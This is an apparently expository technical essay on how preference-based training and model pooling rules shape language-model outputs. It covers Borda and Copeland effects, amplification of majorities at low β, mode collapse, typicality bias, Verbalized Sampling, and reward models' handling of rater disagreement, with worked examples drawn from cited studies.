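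They also applied the two rankings to a Pew Research Center survey, in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The Borda ranking put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while average reward put "not at all likely" first. Training on average reward yields the logarithmic pool, so the example runs against the usual suspicion about multiplying, since the average favoured an extreme answer while the comparisons favoured a lukewarm one.

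### Broad acceptability and the choice of alternatives

Halpern and colleagues link the Borda result directly to blandness. They write that Borda rewards broad acceptability, so it can favour an inoffensive answer over a distinctive one that attracts both strong support and strong opposition. Yet the distinctive answer won in the 65–35 voucher case. With two opposed camps and three answers, the majority's favourite wins every pairwise contest, however acceptable both camps find the compromise.

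Adding a fourth answer can reverse the outcome even if nobody changes their opinion of the original three. Suppose supporters outnumber opponents 55 to 45. With three answers, training on comparisons at β = 0.1 gives vouchers for every family 75% of the final policy's probability and the compromise 20%. The fourth answer is a badly run version of the low-income scheme, which both camps rank just below the compromise. The compromise beats it in every comparison, but vouchers for every family beat it in only 55%, because opponents prefer even a badly run limited scheme to vouchers for everyone. The compromise now has the highest Borda count and gets about 98% of the probability.

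Raters usually compare answers generated by a language model, which may produce many weak versions of one answer and few of another. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups and three answers in which raising one answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first. More data wouldn't remove the effect. A pull to the middle can therefore come from how a developer sampled answers, without any change in what people want.

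Some developers first reduce each comparison to the answer most raters preferred. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many pairwise contests an answer wins and ignores the margins. In the four-answer example, vouchers for every family come first again because they win all three of their contests by 55 to 45. The compromise's unanimous victory over the badly run scheme counts as only one win.

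Ignoring strength of preference can also hurt minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. Including it could still produce a higher average reward, since it would help a poor student a lot and only slightly inconvenience a rich one. They add that giving full weight to intense preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

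They also identify a case in which the fitted reward and the average reward give the same ranking. Individual opinions must scatter around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from answer to answer. Two raters who differ only by random noise may meet this condition, but the voucher camps don't, because they disagree sharply about the extremes and hardly at all about the compromise.

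A test on real data shows that a model trained on two objectives can land about halfway between them overall without compromising on any single prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data, in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They tested each model on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. Because no pair included a compromise answer, the combined model reached 25% by following different objectives on different prompts.

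### From a majority to near-unanimity

When only two answers compete, there is no middle for training to favour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the ideal policy for this case. If a share p of raters prefers answer y, then for both RLHF and DPO

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

The fitted reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), and dividing it by β before exponentiating raises the odds to the power 1/β. If both answers start out equally likely, an 80–20 split at β = 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even a 55–45 split becomes 88–12 at β = 0.1, and a 51–49 split becomes 98–2 at β = 0.01. The policy matches the raters' shares only at β =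 1.

This narrows the model's outputs without moving them toward a middle position, which fits the complaint that models present one view as the only one. It can happen even without disagreement between people, because the formula contains only p. One rater who picks an answer 80% of the time produces the same policy as a population in which 80% always pick it. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. A writer with a mild preference for one would use both, but the trained model would use the preferred word nearly every time.

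Whether the amplification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. Following the majority is a sensible way to remove errors, but it makes less sense for a question like how to reduce income inequality, which they give as an example of where a model should reflect the range of opinion. They propose Soft Preference Learning, a training method that lets developers control variety separately from closeness to the starting model.

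They also extend the formula to many answers, replacing p with the share of people who like an answer best, so a compromise that is nobody's favourite has no chance. For the population with 20% centrists, the extended formula would give the compromise 0.05% at β = 0.1, compared with the 97% that results from fitting a reward to the comparisons. The results differ because the extension assumes that a single score per answer can describe everyone's choices. That assumption can hold when raters differ only by noise around a shared opinion, but not when they form opposed camps. The two-answer formula doesn't need it, because one score gap can always match one split.

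### When only comparisons count

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) applies reward sizes and comparisons to the same preferences to separate their effects. In its example, three models, each trained on its own raters' preferences, choose among three possible answers. The first model's rewards for answers A, B and C are 6, 0 and 0.3. The rewards for each of the other two are 0, 1 and 0.5, so C ranks second for all three models. The models update repeatedly, and a penalty keeps each one close to a weighted geometric mean of the policies it observes. The pattern of who observes whom gives the first model a quarter of the influence and the others three-eighths each.

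If every model judges its answers against a fixed standard, reward sizes count. The influence-weighted rewards of A, B and C are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.45, and all three models settle on A. If they judge their answers against one another's current answers, only the probability of winning a comparison counts. A gap of 6 then produces a 99.8% preference, which is not much more than the 73% produced by a gap of 1. B beats A with an influence-weighted probability of 55%, and all three models settle on B. (This version approximates, on average over the rounds, a voting rule called a maximal lottery.)

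C doesn't win in either version. Its 0.3 is far below the first model's average of 3 for A and B, and its 0.5 only equals the other models' average, so it fails the condition for a compromise. It also loses to both A and B in comparisons. The contrast between A and B is less robust because it depends on who has influence. With equal influence, A would beat B with 51% probability and so win under both rules.

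Vojnović distinguishes this process from ordinary RLHF, in which a developer reconciles people's preferences once, before optimizing the model. For RLHF, the example only illustrates what changes when the sizes of rewards no longer matter. In another version, each of the three models stays tied to its own starting policy, and they never converge on one answer.

The averaged-reward identity also fails for some common training methods. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, scores each answer relative to others the model has just produced for the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that this method aggregates preferences in a fundamentally different way from logarithmic pooling. With groups of two, its reward amounts to a pairwise comparison. A model trained on people's averaged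 rewards therefore does not necessarily approximate their logarithmic pool.

### Collapse without disagreement

A single rater's rewards can also narrow a model to one answer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the ideal policy of KL-penalized training is varied to begin with. *Mode collapse* is a model's habit of giving nearly the same answer each time although many would be acceptable. For any two answers, the ideal policy satisfies

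π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as a common setting. A reward model can easily produce a gap of 0.1 between two good poems, whether because of a real difference, an error or a slight shared taste for familiar phrasing. The language model then almost never writes the lower-scoring poem.

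Their title is stronger than their result, because they show that the ideal policy can spread its probability over several good answers if β is large enough, or if the rewards and starting probabilities happen to balance. When β is low, however, the target itself allows almost no variety.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts the loss. The formulas support the second account, since a larger β always weakens the effect of a given reward gap. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that, without a penalty, a model that puts all its probability on one of several equally good answers already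 earns the highest possible reward, so nothing in the objective favours using the others. Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that the penalty controls both variety and how close the model stays to its starting policy. A developer who raises β to preserve variety therefore also preserves more of that policy's faults.

### Where training departs from the ideal

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential in the formula equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities should stay as it was in the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a case by asking a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarding either number equally if the format was right. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The ideal policy would have kept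 the original mixture, so the training objective did not favour this loss of variety.

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a model learns from answers it has just written. Any loss of variety in those answers makes the training data less varied, which can reduce variety further. They had a model invent people with a name, a birthplace and a job, and treated every correctly formatted answer as equally good. DPO reduced variety more when the training answers came from the current model than when they came from a fixed collection. The task used one prompt and a rule-based reward, so disagreement between raters did not affect the result.

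A model may also be unable to represent its ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where answers are either valid or invalid, and predicts that for a model with this limitation, a small β pushes training towards a few reliable answers. Suppose one reachable policy keeps the starting variety and is valid 95% of the time, while another concentrates on a single answer and is valid 99% of the time. If that answer originally made up a tenth of the valid ones, the narrower policy's KL divergence is about 2.3 nats higher. Its expected reward is 0.04 higher, but its KL penalty is also higher, by 0.23 at β = 0.1 and by 0.023 at β = 0.01. Training therefore favours the broader policy at the larger β and the narrower one at the smaller β.

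Training can also fall short of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward, and counted how many of ten answers to each test prompt differed in substance. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after another standard method, with standard errors of about 0.25. Training increased the variety of word sequences but reduced the variety of meaning on a measure based on text embeddings (numerical representations of content). A finite training run stops well before it reaches the ideal policy, and a model can gain reward by improving all its answers without settling on one.

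## Multiplying word by word compared with multiplying whole answers

The pools in the earlier examples combine the probabilities of complete answers, but a language model doesn't compute those directly. It writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. To pool whole answers exactly, a developer would need the total Z over every text the models could write, and there are far too many texts to add up. Most systems therefore combine the models' next-token probabilities, rescale them to sum to one, draw a token and repeat.

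This shortcut changes the result even for averaging. A linear pool over whole answers picks one model at random to generate the entire answer. Averaging next-token probabilities is equivalent to picking a new model at random for each token, as Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*. A token-level average of the two voucher camps could begin with a supporter's "Yes, because" and continue with an opponent's reason. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) argues for multiplying instead for a related reason, which is that a token only one model favours can lead into text the other models would not have written.

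### How a stock phrase can win

Token-level multiplication has a different problem. Suppose one model completes "My favourite physicist is" and another completes "My favourite author is". Both begin with "a" 80% of the time and "Carl" 20% of the time, and always follow "Carl" with "Sagan". After "a", the first model writes "scientist" 95% of the time and the second writes "novelist" 95% of the time. Both write "great guy" the remaining 5% of the time, so neither ever uses the other's noun.

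| Answer | Each model alone | Logarithmic pool, token by token | Logarithmic pool, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a great guy | 4% | 80% | 17% |
| Carl Sagan | 20% | 20% | 83% |

Each model alone is five times as likely to write "Carl Sagan" as "a great guy", yet the token-level pool reverses the order. At the first step, the models agree that "a" is likely. At the second, "great guy" is the only continuation they share, so rescaling raises it from 5% to 100%. The whole-answer pool doesn't discard that 5%. In general,

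whole-answer pool ∝ token-level pool × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

where Z_t is the total before rescaling at step t, and T is the number of steps. For "a great guy" the right-hand side is 0.8 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.04, and for "Carl Sagan" it is 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. With a plain product, the difference is larger still: "a great guy" gets 94% token by token and 4% over whole answers.

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) use this correction in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* and show the same failure when a single model has to obey a rule. They asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters, and blocked each token that would break the rule. One attempt reached "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and could not continue sensibly. The procedure had allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, without checking whether the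 word could be finished within the limit.

Multiplying token by token and multiplying whole answers can give different results even when the models are identical, if the exponents sum to more than one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that raising each next-token probability to a power, as lowering a model's temperature does, isn't the same as raising the probabilities of whole texts to that power. Sharpening token by token favours openings with many unlikely endings. Suppose a model starts 60% of its answers with an opening that has six equally likely endings, and 40% with an opening that has only one. Multiplying the model by a copy of itself token by token raises the first opening's share to 69%, while multiplying whole answers lowers it to 27%.

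In this example, the token-level product also gives more varied answers than the whole-answer product. Its effective number of answers is 6.4, compared with 2.9 for the whole-answer product and 5.7 for the original model. A developer who replaced the token-level shortcut with the exact whole-answer calculation might therefore get less generic but also less varied answers.

### The physicist and the author

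In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment by Lew and colleagues to run the physicist-and-author test on GPT-2, a 2019 model. They multiplied the model's policies under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who were also authors. They generated 200 completions with a search guided by the token-level product, then scored each one twice, once with that product and once by multiplying its whole-text probabilities under the two prompts.

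Multiplying penalized completions that suited only one prompt, such as "James Baldwin". But the token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Chan and colleagues explain that openings such as "a" and "my" are likely after both prompts, so they score well before the rest of the sentence is known. As a check, they scored the same completions under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". Its probabilities correlated with the whole-text product at 0.958 and with the token-level product at 0.090, and the second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

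Models that produce different content still tend to begin sentences in similar ways, so they overlap most on generic openings. Two voucher models might both start with "Education is", and the few continuations they share after that are likely to be platitudes. Some of the blandness of multiplied models may therefore come from the token-level approximation, and a developer could remove that part without changing whose preferences count.

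This small illustration uses an old model, one pair of prompts and very short completions. The figure of 0.958 may also overstate how well the whole-text product works, because all three prompts use the same model, which would probably assign a low probability to an oddly worded completion after any of them.

Whole-text products have a weakness too, a bias towards short answers. In a logarithmic pool, each Z_t is at most 1, and a longer answer has more of them. If Z_t were 0.95 at every step, the correction would cut the probability of a 100-token answer about 60 times as much as that of a 20-token answer. Lew and colleagues describe a similar bias in searches for a single model's most probable text, one of which completed "The Fed says" with just "no". Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, 2020) use the term "likelihood trap"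 for a related pattern, in which very probable texts are often surprisingly poor.

Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, compared the two levels using small models, one at a time. They applied two common methods that discard unlikely tokens, then rescaled the remaining probabilities either at each step or once over whole texts. In most settings, rescaling over whole texts gave text less similar to human writing, and rescaling at each step gave longer and less repetitive text. They didn't multiply different models, but their result is a reason to doubt that exact whole-text products would always read better.

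Combining models token by token can also fail for reasons unrelated to multiplying. In *When to Ensemble*, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) averaged two models' predictions at every token of long mathematical solutions. Accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 74.8% for the better model alone. The models split words into tokens differently, so one could have to continue from a fragment such as "So" when it would normally write "Sofia" as one token. Combining the models only at selected tokens raised accuracy to 77.6%.

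### From the minimum to the maximum

Chan and colleagues place the linear and logarithmic pools in a single family of generalized means:

π(y) ∝ (Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y)^τ)^(1/τ)

Setting τ to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting it approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool, also called the product. Before rescaling, each answer's probability approaches the lowest that any member gives it as τ goes to minus infinity, and the highest as τ goes to plus infinity. The table applies this family of pools to the flexible voucher camps, one of which gives the three answers 70%, 29% and 1%, and the other 1%, 29% and 70%.

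| Rule | τ | Vouchers for all | Low-income only | No vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 18% | 63% | 18% |
| Linear pool | 1 | 35.5% | 29% | 35.5% |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| Maximum | +∞ | 41% | 17% | 41% |

Chan and colleagues call the rules with τ at or below zero *consensus-seeking*, because they give an answer zero probability if any member does. Rules with τ above zero are *coverage-seeking*, because they keep an answer possible if any member might give it. Each rule with a finite τ minimizes a weighted sum of divergences from its members, as the linear and logarithmic pools do, though the measure of divergence changes with τ. The minimum and the maximum instead minimize the largest divergence from any member. The linear pool is the only rule in the table that leaves the compromise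 at the 29% both camps gave it. Rules that seek more coverage than the linear pool push it below 29%.

### The case for consensus

Consensus-seeking rules do well on tasks with a right answer. Chan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five tasks, combining each model's policies under two differently worded prompts. They approximated the whole-text pools by sequential Monte Carlo, generating ten drafts in parallel, weighting each by how well it fit the pool, and replacing weak drafts with copies of promising ones. The scores below are estimated probabilities, in per cent, that a randomly drawn answer is correct.

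| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words, Llama | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries, Llama | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| School mathematics, Phi | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics, Qwen | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

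The logarithmic pool beat the linear pool in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model and tied in the other. It beat the better prompt alone in only eight, and never on the multiple-choice questions. A developer who already knows which prompt is better may gain nothing by pooling.

Averaging was at a disadvantage on this measure. As Chan and colleagues point out, the probability that a linear pool answers correctly is the average of its members' probabilities, so it can't exceed the better member's. Scoring each system on its most likely answer would be fairer. If two prompts each give the right answer 40% of the time and spread their errors over many different answers, the right answer is also the linear pool's most likely one, even though its probability is still 40%.

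The better approximation helped the consensus-seeking rules. When Phi sorted words, the logarithmic pool scored 26.2% token by token and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo. But the sequential method took longer. On a task that required writing structured data, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per answer, token-level pooling took 1.9 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts took 4.6 seconds.

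A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by multiplying only the scores of finished answers. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) did this in *Product of Experts with LLMs* on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They gave one model 16 versions of each puzzle, rotated, reflected or recoloured, and collected a short list of candidate solutions. They then scored every candidate under 16 further versions and submitted the best two. Multiplying each candidate's probabilities across versions solved 71.6% of the 400 puzzles, compared with 66.6% for averaging them, 68.8% for taking the minimum and 63.5% for taking the maximum. The short lists contained the right solution for 76.0% of the puzzles, so multiplying rarely failed to select the right solution when it was on the list.

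### When agreement is evidence

Multiplication helps here because a correct solution is still correct when the puzzle is rotated, while a mistake often depends on how the model happened to see the grid. Franzen and colleagues support this with a known theorem. If P is the true distribution of solutions and m policies have equal weights,

KL(P‖pool) = (1/m) Σ KL(P‖Pⱼ) + ln Z

Since Z is at most 1, ln Z is at most 0, and it falls as the members disagree more. The logarithmic pool is therefore at least as close to the truth as its members are on average. In *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper*, Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in simulated control tasks when they pooled policies that differed only in the order of their training data.

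The arithmetic is the same as for the two models whose only shared metaphor for time was a river. Raising the river's probability from 30% to 95% would be a great success if it were the right answer to a math problem and the metaphors unique to each model were errors. The formula works the same way when the request is for metaphors, but there the increase eliminates nearly all the others.

The theorem also holds if P describes a divided population instead of a correct answer. Let P be an even mixture of the two flexible voucher camps. Each camp's policy has a divergence of 1.03 nats from P, and the logarithmic pool has a divergence of 0.24. The linear pool is identical to P, so its divergence is zero. The theorem shows that multiplying does better than a typical member, which is useful when nobody knows the truth, but not that it does better than averaging. If the aim is to reproduce the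 range of views in a population, averaging does that exactly.

The accuracy results therefore don't apply to open-ended requests. Chan and colleagues tested no creative writing or dialogue. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of what output diversity means for different tasks, identifies convergence on predictable or repetitive text as the main failure in creative work.

No published study appears to have directly measured how varied the answers of multiplied language models are. The closest evidence comes from collecting models' answers side by side, as in a linear pool. In *Growing a Tail* (2024), 60 answers from several chatbots to a question about nineteenth-century figures named only eight different people, the same as the average for a single chatbot. Higher temperatures and prompts that asked for variety often brought the variety of the combined answers into the range of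 30 human responses. Models with the same habits can thus give a narrow set of answers even without multiplication, so an experiment on multiplication would need a linear pool of the same models for comparison.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, used combinations of prompts for the opposite purpose to Chan and colleagues. They searched for a set of standing instructions that would each make the same model write differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average diversity of its creative writing rose from 1.92 to 3.43, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

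Measuring a whole-text product would be harder because the sampling method can also reduce variety. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined a sequential Monte Carlo sampler meant to raise one model's whole-text probabilities to the fourth power. By the end of the run, its 64 drafts had only six distinct beginnings among them. An experimenter who took all the answers from one run could mistake the sampler's copying for an effect of combining preferences.

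## What raters share and where they differ

The result of combining preferences depends on what the raters like as well as on the rule the developer uses. If the raters share a taste for familiar text, training favours conventional answers even when they agree about everything. If their tastes differ, a single reward may lose those differences. Both can make a model's answers bland, but only the loss of differences comes from combining preferences.

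An invented example shows how shared and individual preferences interact. Ten people rate eleven metaphors for time. Each gives a reward of 0.3 to a favourite that nobody else shares, 0.1 to the river because it is familiar, and 0 to the rest. With a uniform starting policy and β = 0.02, a model trained on any one person's rewards uses that person's favourite more than 99.9% of the time. A model trained on the average reward uses the river 77% of the time, although it is nobody's favourite, because averaging leaves the river's reward at 0.1 but reduces each favourite's to 0.03. If the ten people had no favourites and shared only the mild liking for rivers, the model would use the river 94% of the time. Disagreement therefore makes the pooled model more varied than unanimity would, but much less varied than the ten separate models taken together.

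### A shared taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the shared taste *typicality bias*. They expect it on psychological grounds, since people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model a rater's reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Here u(y) is the real usefulness of the answer, and ln π₀(y) is its log-probability under a base model, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

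To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people score each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, and found that the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

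But one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or better organized, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability. Part of the estimated α could therefore reflect quality rather than raters' preference for familiar text. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a bias that raters share.

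### How a mild bias becomes a strong one

Substituting the biased reward into the ideal RLHF policy gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((u(y) + α ln π₀(y))/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

because exp((α/β) ln π₀(y)) is the same as π₀(y)^(α/β). When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β.

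With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that power is 6, so an answer that starts out twice as likely as another ends up 64 times as likely. Three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would move to about 95%, 4% and 0.4%, and the effective number of jokes would fall from 2.8 to 1.2. The policy becomes more generic as well as narrower, because it favors the joke that was already the most common.

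The power resembles the one that turns a majority into near-unanimity, but it applies to how common an answer was in the starting model rather than to how many raters liked it. A company could therefore replace its rater pool with a single editor and still get generic text, if that editor preferred familiar text as raters usually do.

The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 must be adjusted for answer length before they can be used in the formula. They are based on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is that average multiplied by the number of tokens. If all answers have T tokens, the power becomes 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this is about 1.6 for a ten-token joke and 1.06 for a 100-token answer, so a 2:1 lead would grow to about 3:1 for the joke and 2.1:1 for the longer answer. These figures also assume that HelpSteer's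 helpfulness scores and the trained reward use the same scale.

The formula also assumes that RLHF starts from the base model. Developers usually start from a fine-tuned model, and then the bias still pulls towards text that is probable under the base model, but doesn't necessarily sharpen the fine-tuned model's distribution. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters have the bias, but weaker evidence for the larger claim in *Verbalized Sampling* that the bias plays a central role in mode collapse.

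### Asking for several answers at once

The method the paper is named after requires no retraining. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, they got the same pun about a mugging each time. They then asked for five jokes together, each with its probability, and got five different ones. Their explanation is that the typical response to a request for one joke is the stock joke, while a request for a whole distribution typically gets a varied set.

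They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, generating 30 texts per prompt. The diversity scores below are averages across models and measure how far apart the texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | One text at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

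Verbalized Sampling thus made the texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human judges rated how different pairs of texts were on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, however, the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly all of the increase came from adding probabilities.

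*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model could think of. Its measure adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that a set of that size could reach. With 50 answers per open-ended prompt, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain request, 8.7% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 7.3% with the original Verbalized Sampling instructions. A small Llama model scored 10.0%, 9.2% and 9.1%. On questions with a fixed set of correct answers, asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. The two papers used different prompts and measures, so their results can both be right, but most of the benefit seems to come from requesting many answers together.

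Asking models for long lists of answers increases variety but lowers average quality. Liu and colleagues picked one of 18 models at random for each prompt and collected 50 answers one at a time. About 14 were distinct, and their average quality was 4.9 out of 10. When they asked for full lists instead, the number of distinct answers doubled to 28, but average quality fell to 3.7. Answers also got worse further down the list.

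Whichever request works best, the gains show that a trained model can still produce answers it rarely gives when asked for only one. They don't confirm that typicality bias made those answers rare, because asking for a list would bring them back equally well if the cause were a low β or a chance error in the reward model. The bias also doesn't make collapse inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give *more* varied answers than the texts they should match.

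### What raters disagree about

Most public datasets don't show disagreement between raters, because they have one rater per comparison or publish only the combined verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets built mainly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. *Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

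They then read samples of the contested pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words to work through six considerations, while the other took 53 to say that it depends on the person. Raters who disagree about these answers don't hold opposed views about necklaces. Everyday disagreement is therefore closer to Shirali and colleagues' example of people who want short or long summaries than to the voucher camps. Pooling such ratings could produce answers of medium length without moving the model towards the middle on any public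 question. Some differences also depend on the occasion, since the same person may want 53 words one day and 356 another.

### How reward models score contested answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one version of the reward model on the majority's choice for each pair in these datasets, and another on every rater's individual choice. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to its own preferred answer, on pairs not used in training.

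| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all raters | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strongly contested | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

These reward models were about as confident on pairs that raters disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about. A model that distinguished contested pairs would give them preference probabilities much closer to 50%. Training on every rater's judgments lowered the models' confidence on both kinds of pair but hardly helped to separate them.

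The standard formula can represent an even split, but it is hard to predict the split for new answers from their text alone. Training at a low β then turns a predicted 80% preference into near-certainty, whether or not the raters agreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that the reward models favor one side instead of learning a middle-ground reward. This kind of disagreement makes a model's answers less varied but not more moderate.

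They also built reward models that predict a spread of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. They measured how often each model ranked a pair of answers that raters disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, where guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, the ordinary reward model scored 46%. The version that predicted an average and a variance scored 62%, and it predicted which answer raters preferred no less accurately. The best score on HelpSteer2 was 65%, so a developer who relied on these models to identify disagreement would still misclassify many pairs.

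In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness by asking three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. They then retrained the model to score two answers further apart when ten simulated judgements agreed and closer together when they split, which raised the lower correlation to 0.63. The estimates are three people's guesses about what others would prefer, so they can't show how a real population would divide.

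Replacing the human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner about as often when human raters disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). For unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Developers who train or select models with such a judge may get more answers that cover several interpretations without committing to one, regardless of what human raters would have chosen.

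### Candidate answers that are too alike

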